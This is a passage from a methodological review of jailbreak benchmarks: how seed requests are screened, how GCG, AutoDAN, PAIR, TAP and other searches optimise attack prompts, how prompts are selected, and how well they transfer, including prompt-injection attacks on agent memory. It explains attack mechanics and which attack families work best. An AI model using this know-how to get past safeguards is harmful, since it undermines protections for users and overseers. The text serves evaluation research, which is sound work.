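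Real files of harmful requests probably have far fewer than half their requests at the threshold. If 5% of requests had a 50% chance of compliance and the other 95% had a 2% chance, the model would comply in the second round with about 3.3% of the requests it had refused once. That rate is small, but it matters when comparing a 0% baseline with an attack that succeeds 5% of the time.

Selection in the other direction makes defences look more effective than they are. If the builder in the first example keeps only the requests that the model answered, the first-round rate is 100% by construction, and the second-round rate is about 48%. A defence that does nothing, if added before the second round, would seem to have blocked about half of the harmful responses.

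The remedy is to measure the baseline rate on fresh responses that were not used to choose the requests. In the first example, the fresh baseline and the useless jailbreak would both score 18%, correctly showing no difference. Neither figure estimates the share of the original 1,000 requests that the model would have answered, which is 26%, because a fresh baseline does not undo the selection.

Screening can also be unfair to models not used for it. Suppose the builder screens with model A, and model B is equally safe but tends to comply with different requests. A's rate on the remaining requests drops to 18%, while B's stays at 26%, because A's refusals don't predict B's. A fresh baseline for each model would show the 8-point gap without explaining it. Two of the nine models that Souly and colleagues screened with, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, later served as targets in their own experiments.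 This does little harm in those experiments, which mainly compared judges and jailbreak methods, but it would matter when ranking those two models against newer ones.

### How MLCommons chose its seed requests

Maple and colleagues used response-based screening to look for requests that some models answer and most refuse. They began with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, the ordinary safety test that MLCommons runs without jailbreaks. They sent these to 12 models, and an automated judge labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Within each hazard category, the team then took three steps:

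1. They dropped every request that drew fewer than two unsafe responses from the 12 models.
2. They ranked the rest by the number of safe responses and kept the top 75.
3. Two human reviewers picked 24 of the 75, favouring short, direct requests with a clearly harmful aim that would survive rewriting by many different jailbreak methods.

The team required at least two unsafe responses to show that a request could lead to real harm and that the result did not depend on one unusual model. They ranked requests by safe responses so that most models would have some refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to break down. They left out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice such as legal or medical questions, because a response there mostly needs a disclaimer to count as safe, and someone who goes to the trouble of a jailbreak will ignore disclaimers.

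Together, the rules favour requests that two of the 12 models answered and ten refused. They exclude any request that all 12 refused, however dangerous it was. The benchmark is therefore of little use for measuring how well attacks work on the requests that models refuse most consistently, although a successful attack on those would be especially worrying.

The rules also required each chosen request to have drawn unsafe responses from at least 2 of the 12 screening models, or 16.7%. If the eight target models had behaved in the same way, at least 352 of their 2,112 responses to the plain requests would have been unsafe, but 234 were, or 11.08%. The drop was much steeper for violent crimes, where the same minimum would give 32 unsafe responses out of 192 and the judge found 3, or 1.56%. Maple and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is calculated here from their selection rule and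 published rates.

Chance could explain a large drop. Suppose a category starts with 1,000 requests, about the average for AILuminate, and each has a 4% chance of drawing an unsafe response from any model. About 81 would still draw two or more unsafe responses from 12 models. That is enough to fill the 75 places, although these requests are no riskier than the ones left out. On fresh responses, their rate of unsafe responses would fall from at least 16.7% to 4%. Chance is a slightly weak explanation for violent crimes, because a true rate of 4% would produce three or fewer unsafe responses out of 192 only about one time in 20.

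Judge error could have the same effect, since two wrongly flagged refusals are enough for a request to qualify. (The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a validation test, though that test used responses to jailbreaks, which are harder to label.)

The drop could also come from the change in the panel of models. If two of the 12 were very lax, they could have supplied both unsafe responses to every request, and a target panel without such models would have a much lower rate. Maple and colleagues do not name the 12, so outsiders cannot check this or tell whether any of them were also among the eight targets.

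The human reviewers may have added to the drop by preferring requests with an obviously harmful aim, which models usually refuse. If such a request got two unsafe responses, luck or a mistake by the judge is a more likely reason than it would be for a borderline request.

On the fresh responses, sexual content, hate and privacy stayed above 16.7%, while the other eight categories fell below it. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern if models answer ordinary requests for sexual content much more often than ordinary requests about violent crime, because each category falls back towards its own average. A change of panel could also produce it, if the lax models in the first panel were lax mainly about violence.

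None of these explanations undermines the comparison between plain and attacked requests, because Maple and colleagues measured the baseline on new responses. They do mean that the 11.08% applies only to 264 unusual requests and does not estimate how often the eight models respond unsafely to AILuminate prompts in general.

### What the attacks added

Across eleven jailbreak methods, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. The three models in the smaller size class had a mean gap of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, so nearly all of the measured effect came from the smaller three. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, also helped make some of the attack prompts, which may have inflated its gap. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the size classes as preliminary because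 they tested so few models.

The results also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks had a mean unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format averaged 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text all averaged between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. A benchmark with more role-play and fewer encodings would have reported a much larger gap between attacks and plain requests, even with the same seed requests.

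The three models with negative gaps were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The gaps may be negative because the models misunderstood requests, gave disguised answers that the judge missed, or refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the content is harmless.

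All three models with negative gaps are in the larger size class. The smaller models evidently understood the attacks well enough to give many more unsafe responses, which is some evidence that the larger models were not simply confused, although a particular encoding could still confuse any of them.

The choice of requests helps make negative gaps possible. If a model refuses every plain request, its baseline is 0% and an attack cannot lower it. Maple and colleagues deliberately picked requests that some models answer, so the rate can fall under attack. For example, a model that keeps the endings of detective novels secret might answer "Should I keep an eye on the butler?" but refuse the same question inside an elaborate role-play, because the role-play looks suspicious. On a set of such questions, the attack would lower the measured rate.

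### The mix of categories

MLCommons gives every hazard category 24 seed requests, so each counts for one eleventh of the total. Equal weights are easy to defend as a convention, but they don't reflect how often people make each kind of request or how much harm an answer could do. The published results by category show how much the overall result depends on these weights.

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
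|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
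| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

A benchmark made up only of the violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons requests would have an average gap of 14.7 points. One made up only of the sexual content and self-harm requests would have a gap of −0.3. Both would use the same models, the same jailbreak methods and the same judge, but one would suggest that jailbreaks are a serious problem and the other that they do nothing. (These averages, and those in the next paragraph, are calculations from the table and do not appear in Maple and colleagues' paper.)

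The unsafe rates under attack are almost the same for the two pairs, at 17.3% and 16.9%. The rates for plain requests differ much more, at 2.6% and 17.2%. The category mix therefore has almost no effect on the ASR here but a very large effect on the Resilience Gap.

Maple and colleagues explain the pattern by how much refusal behaviour an attack can remove. Models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons very reliably, so a successful attack has a lot of refusal to overcome. They also point out that the gap is an absolute difference, so categories that start high have less room to rise.

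Evaluators choose very different mixes of harmful requests. Maple and colleagues mention a security leaderboard by the research group FAR.AI that covers only weapons of mass destruction, explosives and offensive hacking. Its scope suits a study of catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't cover self-harm or hate, which a company deploying a general chatbot also has to worry about.

The mix of request categories can also change how models rank. In HarmBench, the average ASR was fairly similar across subject categories, but models differed substantially in which categories they handled badly. Replacing half of the cybercrime requests with misinformation requests could therefore move particular models up or down the ranking while leaving the average over all models almost unchanged.

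Category figures based on 24 requests are rough. Even if the 192 plain responses about sexual content are treated as independent, the standard error of their unsafe rate is 2.9 points, so the true gap in that category could easily be slightly positive rather than negative. The 15-point contrast between the two pairs is too large to dismiss as sampling error. But it compares the two largest gaps in the table with the two smallest, so regression to the mean would probably narrow it in a repeat with new requests.

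## How are optimised attack prompts made, selected and frozen?

After choosing seed requests, benchmark builders need attack prompts to go with them. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but researchers now also use programs that search for wording that gets past a source model's refusals. Many static benchmarks store the results of these searches, so the attack success rate (ASR) on another model depends partly on what the search optimised, how long it ran and which results the builders kept.

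### The main families of attack

People who write jailbreak templates by hand, such as role-play scenarios, need only ordinary access to a chatbot and follow no formal objective or stopping rule. They try a template, change it if the model refuses, and share it once it seems to work. Chao and colleagues store such prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a crowd-sourced website that has since gone offline. These collections contain the templates that people thought worth sharing, with no record of how many others failed.

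Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automates the search. It adds a suffix, usually gibberish, to the end of the request and improves it by swapping tokens (words or parts of words). The program does not look for harmful responses directly. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response with a fixed affirmative sentence. For the chatbot that keeps the endings of detective novels secret, the sentence might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The program tries to minimise this loss:

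L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(t_j | x, t_1, …, t_(j−1))

In this formula, x is the request with its suffix, t_1 to t_T are the tokens of the affirmative sentence, and P is the probability that the source model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to start with that sentence, and it grows as the sentence becomes less likely. At each step, the program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which token swaps in the suffix would reduce it, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Calculating the gradient requires the source model's parameters. Builders can store the final suffix with the request it was made for.

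AutoDAN, also from 2023, uses a genetic algorithm that scores a starting population of human-written templates, then combines and rewords the best ones to make the next generation. The score again depends on how likely the source model is to give a set affirmative opening, so the program needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients. It stops after a fixed number of generations, or earlier if a candidate gets a response with no standard refusal phrase. The saved prompt is readable text.

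In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the source model's response and a judge's score, and tries again until the judge reports a success or the queries run out. This needs no access to the source model's internals. The attacker model is also given an affirmative opening to elicit, but PAIR's search depends on it much less than GCG's does. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that success rates varied with the model that helped to write the prompts.

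Some benchmarks store more than the final wording of an attack prompt. A JailbreakBench record also includes one response, the number of queries and a label for success or failure. One published example, from a PAIR attack on a small model called Vicuna, lists 30 queries in total and 5 up to the first success. The record does not show how often the same prompt would work if sent again.

The choice of attack family can greatly change the ASR. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an adaptive search through a tree of rewrites succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, while static obfuscation succeeded in 0.17%. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judges called the response harmful. The tree search had the advantage of adjusting its prompts to Opus 4.8, so frozen copies of those prompts would probably do worse on a model that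 the search had never queried.

### The affirmative opening as a proxy

An affirmative opening is an imperfect proxy for a harmful response. The chatbot might begin "Sure, here is the name of the murderer" and then refuse to reveal it. It might also name the murderer without using the expected opening, so a suffix with a high loss could still work.

The opening of a response is still a useful signal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared responses to plain harmful requests that had failed with responses to jailbreak versions of the same requests that had succeeded. The two responses began with the same word in only about 10% of cases.

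A more serious problem for comparing models is that they phrase their responses differently, so the same opening suits some better than others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* tested this with a harmless request for a blog post about a software library, measuring the loss of a "Sure, here's" opening on 25 models. The losses varied widely. Many models with extra safety training had extremely high losses, probably because their training data included openings like this one.

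The request was harmless, so none of those differences reflected a refusal to do harm. But an attack that optimises for this opening needs more steps on a model that rarely uses it. With the same number of steps, it will find fewer successful prompts, and the model will look more robust than it is.

A defence can benefit in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG. It also resisted other attacks that optimise for a set opening to the model's reply, such as AutoDAN, fairly well, but remained vulnerable to PAIR. A benchmark filled with GCG and AutoDAN prompts would therefore rank R2D2 higher than one filled with PAIR prompts.

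Leaving an invisible character out of the target sentence can interfere with the objective. Llama 2 begins each response with a special whitespace token, so the target sentence has to include that token to match what the model would write. In a test on 100 HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded at some point in the first 250 steps for 91% of requests with the token in place and 63% without it.

Other details had smaller effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, ASRs ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat template, numerical precision and rules for allowed tokens. Omitting the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, reduced the rate to 47%. A paper would report all of these versions as "GCG on Llama 3.1 8B".

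### Search budgets, discarded failures and the best configuration

A longer search usually finds more successes, so comparing attacks with different budgets can be misleading. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* estimates that GCG's standard settings require 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) per request, while PAIR needs up to about 60,000, plus the judge's computation. But GCG can reach a substantial ASR in far fewer steps than its standard settings allow, so a comparison at those settings makes it look less efficient than it is.

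Attacks differ even more when measured by queries. For Llama 2 behind a filter that blocks gibberish, JailbreakBench's leaderboard lists an average of 25 queries for a random search, 2,205 for PAIR and 12.8 million for GCG. The random search started from suffixes found by earlier searches on the same model, so its 25 queries may not include those searches. The number and arrangement of attempts also matter, and Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing them.

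A fixed search budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a toy task in which the only forbidden output was the word "purple". As the researchers trained models more heavily against producing it, GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps, up to 3,000 for one defended model. A tester who stopped every search at 500 steps could have recorded an attack as failed when it only needed more steps.

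The builders then have to decide whether to keep the prompts from failed searches. Suppose a program searches for one attack prompt for each of 100 requests and succeeds on 60. On a new model, each of the 60 successful prompts works half the time, and the last prompt from each of the 40 failed searches works 5% of the time. The expected ASR is 32% if the file includes all 100 prompts and 50% if the builders discard the failures.

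Dropping failures also removes the requests that the source model refused most firmly, so the file can't be used to test whether another model would answer them. Keeping failures has a drawback too, since a prompt that never worked on any model is a weak test of a new one. Builders can reasonably choose either, but an ASR is hard to interpret unless they report how many searches failed.

Most published attacks come with several settings or variants, so Maple and colleagues tried a range of configurations for the MLCommons benchmark on about 15 development requests and three models. They kept the configurations with the highest ASRs across the three models.

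Choosing the best result from a small test selects for luck as well as strength. If ten configurations all have a true ASR of 30%, and each gets 45 responses (15 requests on three models), the best of the ten will score about 40% on average. On new requests it would average 30%, another case of regression to the mean. Maple and colleagues excluded the development requests from the benchmark, so this effect does not inflate their published results.

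Any real advantage that the winning configurations had on those three models carries over into the benchmark. The resulting ASR describes attacks close to their best documented settings, so it is more informative about a careful attacker than about someone who uses a method's defaults. It is also partly fitted to the three models. The team excluded as targets all models used to create or tune the attacks, except Qwen 2.5 7B, which was included by accident.

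When an attack prompt's transformation was invalid or incomplete, they also replaced the prompt with one from another attack in the same category. This is sensible, because a garbled prompt is a poor test of a model's safety. But the replacement probably also raises the ASR, since a real attacker's garbled prompts would mostly fail.

### Stopping at the first success

Many searches stop as soon as one response counts as a success. This saves computing time, but it may fill a benchmark with fragile prompts.

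If a program improves a prompt in small steps and tests each version once at temperature 0, where the source model gives nearly the same response every time, the first version to succeed is probably only just past the refusal threshold. A slightly different system message, lower numerical precision or a routine update to the model could turn the response back into a refusal. If the program had continued until the prompt was well past the threshold, the same small change would usually have made no difference.

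At higher temperatures, the program may stop before it reaches the threshold. Suppose the first version of the prompt has a compliance probability of 5%, and each later version adds 5 percentage points. The program sends each version once and stops at the first success. On average, the saved prompt has a compliance probability of about 26%, and it exceeds 50% only about three times in 100. A file of such prompts would have an ASR of 100% on the source model when the builders saved it, but about 26% when they tested it again on the same model, because the original successes were partly luck.

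*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. Its attack randomly changes a request, for example by altering the capitalisation, and sends new versions until one draws a harmful response. The researchers took text prompts that had worked once and resent each one 100 times to the same model at temperature 1. On average, the prompts worked about 30% of the time. The figure was 46% for Claude Sonnet and 15% for Gemini Pro. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing.

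This confirms that a first success can be a poor guide to a prompt's strength on its own source model. If the argument is right, prompts from a search that stops at the first success should also fail on other models more often than prompts from a search that continues. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides some indirect support for this prediction. It measured each prompt's strength as its average score over ten responses, and found that prompts that were stronger on one model were more likely to succeed on another. But it compared prompts in a fixed set and did not vary the stopping rule. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two kinds of search, so this part of the argument remains a prediction.

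This prediction might be wrong for three reasons. PAIR can rewrite a whole prompt between attempts, so its first success may land far beyond the threshold. A search that continues after its first success may also start to exploit peculiarities of the source model, which would make the prompt stronger against that model but not against others. And if the continued search optimises an affirmative opening, a lower loss does not guarantee a more harmful response.

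Even the stopping rule a method uses can be unclear. According to *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), the original GCG stops when it finds a successful suffix or reaches 500 steps. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* instead groups GCG with methods that finish optimising a prompt and then test it once. If a benchmark's prompts are described only as "made with GCG", readers therefore can't tell whether the search stopped at the first success or ran to the end.

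### Selecting prompts with Jailbreak Distillation

Builders can also collect far more attack prompts than they need and keep the ones that work on several models. Zhang and colleagues developed this approach, called Jailbreak Distillation, in May 2025.

They began with 200 seed requests from HarmBench and four small open-weight models, which they call development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They ran four existing attacks against each of them to create a pool of candidates:

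- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which works like PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones;
- Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques;
- AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it goes;
- Adversarial Reasoning, in which an attacker model uses the probability of a set opening as feedback.

The budgets were unequal here too. PAP produced five prompts per request with each attacker model, and Adversarial Reasoning produced one. Running even half of AutoDAN-Turbo's original schedule would have taken more than a week on one high-end GPU, so the team shortened it after noticing that few new strategies appeared later in the search.

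The team then chose 500 prompts from the pool, using four different selection rules:

- Random selection ignores how the development models responded.
- Rank by success counts how many of the four development models each prompt broke and keeps the prompts with the highest counts.
- Best per goal goes through the seed requests in turn. For each request, it takes the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that request, and it repeats the cycle until it has 500 prompts.
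- Combined selection takes the most successful prompt for each of the 200 requests, then fills the other 300 places by rank, whatever the request.

Requiring success on several models reduces the role of luck. Suppose that half the prompts in a pool have a 30% chance of working on any model and the other half have a 90% chance. A prompt that has worked once will work on a new model 75% of the time on average. One that has worked on four models out of four will do so 89% of the time. (This assumes that all the models are equally vulnerable, which real models are not.)

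Zhang and colleagues tested the selected prompts on ten models not used to build the benchmark, and called the average ASR across these models "effectiveness". It was 53.1% for random selection, 73.3% for best per goal, 80.3% for combined selection and 81.8% for rank by success. The models, judge and candidate pool were the same each time, so the selection rule alone changed the average ASR by almost 29 percentage points.

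Part of the gain from ranking by success came from dropping difficult requests. The 500 prompts covered only 155 of the 200 seed requests (77.5%). Averaged over the ten models, at least one prompt worked on 66.9% of all 200 requests, compared with 66.7% under random selection. Ranking by success therefore produced many more successful responses but hardly increased the share of requests on which any prompt worked. Best per goal covered every request and raised that share to 85.4%.

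In a separate test of the prompts ranked by success, all 13 held-out models had ASRs above 60%, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Ten of the 13 had higher rates than the average for the four development models, even though the team had picked the prompts because they worked on those models. Zhang and colleagues point out that one of the four, Llama 2 7B, is unusually cautious, which lowers the average.

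The 13 did not include a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful responses inside the model. In the main test of ten models, the ASR on this version was only 7.0%, so the other nine must have averaged about 90% to bring the overall figure to 81.8%. Prompts that work on four ordinary models evidently work on many other ordinary models, but this result gives no reason to expect them to work on a model with a different kind of protection.

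### Why the most effective prompts can be poor at ranking models

Zhang and colleagues also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for ASR do not overlap. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the table converts the published percentages into numbers of pairs. It orders the sets by average ASR and includes the prompts made by each attack on its own, along with three existing sets. DAN is a family of human-written templates, and WildJailbreaks applies human-devised tactics to new requests.

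| Set of prompts | Average ASR | Pairs separated, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 |
| DAN templates | 27.4% | 34 |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 48.6% | 40 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 51.3% | 39 |
| TAP | 52.4% | 39 |
| Jailbreak Distillation, random selection | 53.1% | 39 |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 39 |
| PAP | 69.9% | 35 |
| Jailbreak Distillation, best per goal | 73.3% | 38 |
| Jailbreak Distillation, combined selection | 80.3% | 34 |
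| Jailbreak Distillation, rank by success | 81.8% | 32 |

Sets with average ASRs between about 50% and 65% separate the most pairs of models, and sets with averages near 0% or 100% separate fewer, as the threshold curve predicts. In the earlier example, a one-unit difference in margin changed the ASR by 23 points at the threshold but by only about 3 points well past it. With 500 prompts, the confidence intervals would be far apart in the first case and just overlap in the second.

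The ranked set looks even weaker without the model that has circuit breakers. That model's score of 7.0% is far below all the others, so it accounts for nine of the 32 separated pairs. The set separates only 23 of the 36 pairs among the other models.

Average ASR alone does not determine separability. A file in which half the prompts always work and half never do would average 50% without separating any models. Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in benchmarks they built from multi-turn conversations using four other attacks. Combined selection had both the highest average ASR, 78.1%, and the highest separability, with 36 pairs. Best per goal averaged 64.0% and separated only 28 pairs. Builders who want to rank models therefore need to measure separability directly, because a moderate ASR does not guarantee it.

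The rankings were more stable than the rates. When the team built a new benchmark without any of the 500 prompts in the ranked set, only four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. Removing the Llama models or the Gemma model from the development group changed the order of two or three pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for bias towards the model families used in construction. Removing the two Llama development models changed the ASR of Llama 3.1 70B from 93.8% to 93.6%, and removing the Gemma model lowered that of Gemma 2 27B from 90.2% to 88.6%. They found no evidence of significant bias, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for bias to raise them. A set with an average ASR nearer 50% would have been a more sensitive test.

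## Why can a prompt set made on one model misjudge another?

A program that searches for wording to get past one model's refusals will use whatever works on that model, including quirks that other models don't share. Putting the resulting prompts in a fixed benchmark inflates the measured attack success rate (ASR) of the source model and often of closely related models. An unrelated model can get a low ASR because nobody searched for wording that works on it.

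Suppose two chatbots, A and B, are both meant to keep the endings of detective novels secret. For each of 100 questions, a tester searches for a prompt that gets A to reveal the ending, then sends the finished prompts to both chatbots. A gives away 60 endings and B gives away 20, so B looks three times as safe. To find out whether it is, the tester has to run the same search on B. The table shows two possible results of this second search.

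| Prompts | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|
| Made on A | 60% | 20% |
| Made on B, if the models are equally safe | 20% | 60% |
| Made on B, if B is safer | 50% | 30% |

If the models are equally safe, both average 40% over the two sets of prompts, and the 40-point gap on A's prompts is entirely source-model bias. If B is safer, and A averages 55% while B averages 25%, the real difference is 30 points and the gap on A's prompts overstates it by 10.

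The bias can be calculated from the four rates:

H = [(S_AA + S_BB) − (S_AB + S_BA)] / 2

S_AB is the attack success rate (ASR) of prompts made on model A and sent to model B, and S_AA, S_BA and S_BB are defined the same way. The gap between the models on A's prompts, S_AA − S_AB, equals the difference between their average ASRs across both prompt sets plus a term H. H is 40 points if the models are equally safe and 10 points if B is safer. Calculating H requires all four rates, but a file with only A's prompts supplies just S_AA and S_AB.

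B's 20% still correctly describes how B would fare against someone who copies prompts made on A, but it misleads readers who take it as a measure of B's resistance to people who attack B directly.

Someone could also build this bias into a benchmark on purpose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) altered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to make one chosen model answer wrongly while two others still answered correctly. Some edits did this and changed the models' ranking. When the edits only had to make the chosen model fail, its accuracy and the others' usually fell by amounts within 5 percentage points of each other. Fitting a prompt to one model therefore doesn't always produce a large bias. But these edits had to preserve the meaning of a short question, and a jailbreak search has much more freedom.

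### How well frozen prompts transfer

Early results suggested that optimised prompts worked on almost any model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts that GCG suffixes made on two small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

Transfer now varies much more from model to model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four attacks known for transferring well on six models. These are the success rates with one attempt per request. ("Adaptive" is the name of one particular attack.)

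| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.0% | 23.7% | 26.7% | 98.3% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| AmpleGCG | 94.7% | 12.3% | 19.0% | 92.3% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| DSN | 79.3% | 85.7% | 18.3% | 88.0% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive | 83.3% | 0.1% | 84.9% | 92.7% | 4.5% | 11.9% |

On a benchmark made of GCG prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 would look nearly immune and GPT-3.5 defenceless. Llama 3 looks far safer than Llama 2 on the DSN prompts but far less safe on the Adaptive ones. The ranking of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also reverses. If the attacks' prompts fitted different models, they would produce this pattern, but so could differences in how the attacks work.

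Some newer prompts transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) made prompts on Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model, and sent them unchanged to nine commercial models. The average success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking might reflect how safe the models are or how similarly they respond to Qwen. The study did not separate these possibilities or isolate the effect of safeguards that companies add around their models.

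*JailBound* took its prompts from two branches of a search, one favouring prompts with the highest search values on Qwen and the other favouring prompts at points where Qwen's safety behaviour was most sensitive. Prompts from the sensitivity branch did better on all nine commercial models, by 7.6 to 18.6 points. *JailBound* suggests that the most aggressively optimised prompts may have overfitted to the source model. If so, a builder who keeps the prompts that score best on the source model may be keeping the worst ones for testing other models. The models ranked almost the same on both branches, however, with only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro changing places.

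A transfer rate also needs a baseline, which is how often the model complies without the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimised an image on a small Qwen model and attached it to harmful requests. GPT-5 complied with 26% of the requests with the image and 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20% with the image and 30% without it. A benchmark that reported only the rates with the image would wrongly attribute most of that compliance to the image.

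Two studies of attacks on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, compare frozen prompts with attacks on the target itself. These attacks hide instructions in material that the agent reads, so they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, but the search methods are similar. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) optimised attacks on GPT-5-mini and then reused them on its larger relative GPT-5. The results depended on how the agent stored its memories:

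| Type of memory | GPT-5-mini, prompts made on it | GPT-5, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RAG (searches stored text) | 80% | 70% |
| Context (keeps past text in the prompt) | 60% | 35% |
| Explicit | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 (a memory system) | 85% | 0% |

A tester who used only Mem0 would conclude that GPT-5 was completely safe, while one who used only RAG would see little difference between the models. The researchers think prompts optimised on GPT-5 itself would probably succeed more often, but testing this would have cost too much.

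*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested attacks on GPT-5 directly. Attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to it, but a tree search (TAP) that adjusted its prompts to GPT-5's responses succeeded about 5% of the time. The same kind of search succeeded 45.2% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 4B, so GPT-5 was still much more robust. The fixed attacks ranked GPT-5 correctly against the small models but did not reveal its remaining weakness.

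Prompts sometimes work better on a new model than on the one used to make them. Hong and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

γ = ASR on the target model / ASR on the source model

For PAIR and two other attacks, the average γ was above 1. The team suggest that this happens when the source model is more capable or more safety-aware than the target, because a prompt that fails on the source can still succeed on a weaker model. An average above 1 doesn't rule out source-model bias. In the chatbot example where B is safer, B's prompts succeed on 50% of requests to A and 30% of requests to B, so γ is about 1.7. Without the 10-point bias, γ would be even higher.

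### Identical training, different weaknesses

Two models with the same training can have different weaknesses, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which compared models from repeated training runs.

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Chang and colleagues started with DataDecide, a public collection of models that covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, DataDecide provides three models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining seed, a number that sets the model's random starting values and the order of the text.

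The team gave each of these 75 models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each one answered 3,212 attack prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million responses. The prompts came from public collections, and nobody had tuned them on these models.

For every model and prompt, the team calculated the share of responses that were not refusals, leaving out incoherent ones. They then took pairs of models and correlated their rates across the prompts. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would fall short of a perfect correlation. The team corrected for this with a standard formula:

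corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b measure how reliable each model's rates are. The team estimated each ρ by comparing a model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones and adjusting the result to the full 20 responses.

| Measure | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, new run | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation between prompts' rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
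| A prompt that works at least 9 times in 10 also does so on the other model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| The best attack template is also best on the other model | 67% | 27% | – |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points is reversed on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Changing the order of the post-training examples made almost no difference to which prompts worked. A new pretraining run made a large difference, lowering the correlation between two models' results by 0.173. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest when only the order changed, lower with a new run, and lowest with a new run and a new recipe.

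Reusing the seed did not recreate a model's weaknesses. The team repeated one pretraining run twice, with identical starting values and text order. Models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the figure for a new seed than to the figure for a shared run. Tiny rounding differences in GPU arithmetic grow during training. Retraining a lost model in exactly the same way would probably produce one with noticeably different weaknesses.

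The template results matter most to benchmark builders. Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 placed one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 attack templates. If a builder had tried all the templates on one model and kept the best, a different template would have been best on another run of the same recipe 73% of the time. Sampling noise explains some of this, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, but models from the same run were subject to the same noise and their best template differed only 33% of the time. Even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the order reversed 8.9% of the time on a new run, compared with 0.05% within the same run.

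### Keeping luck out of the comparison

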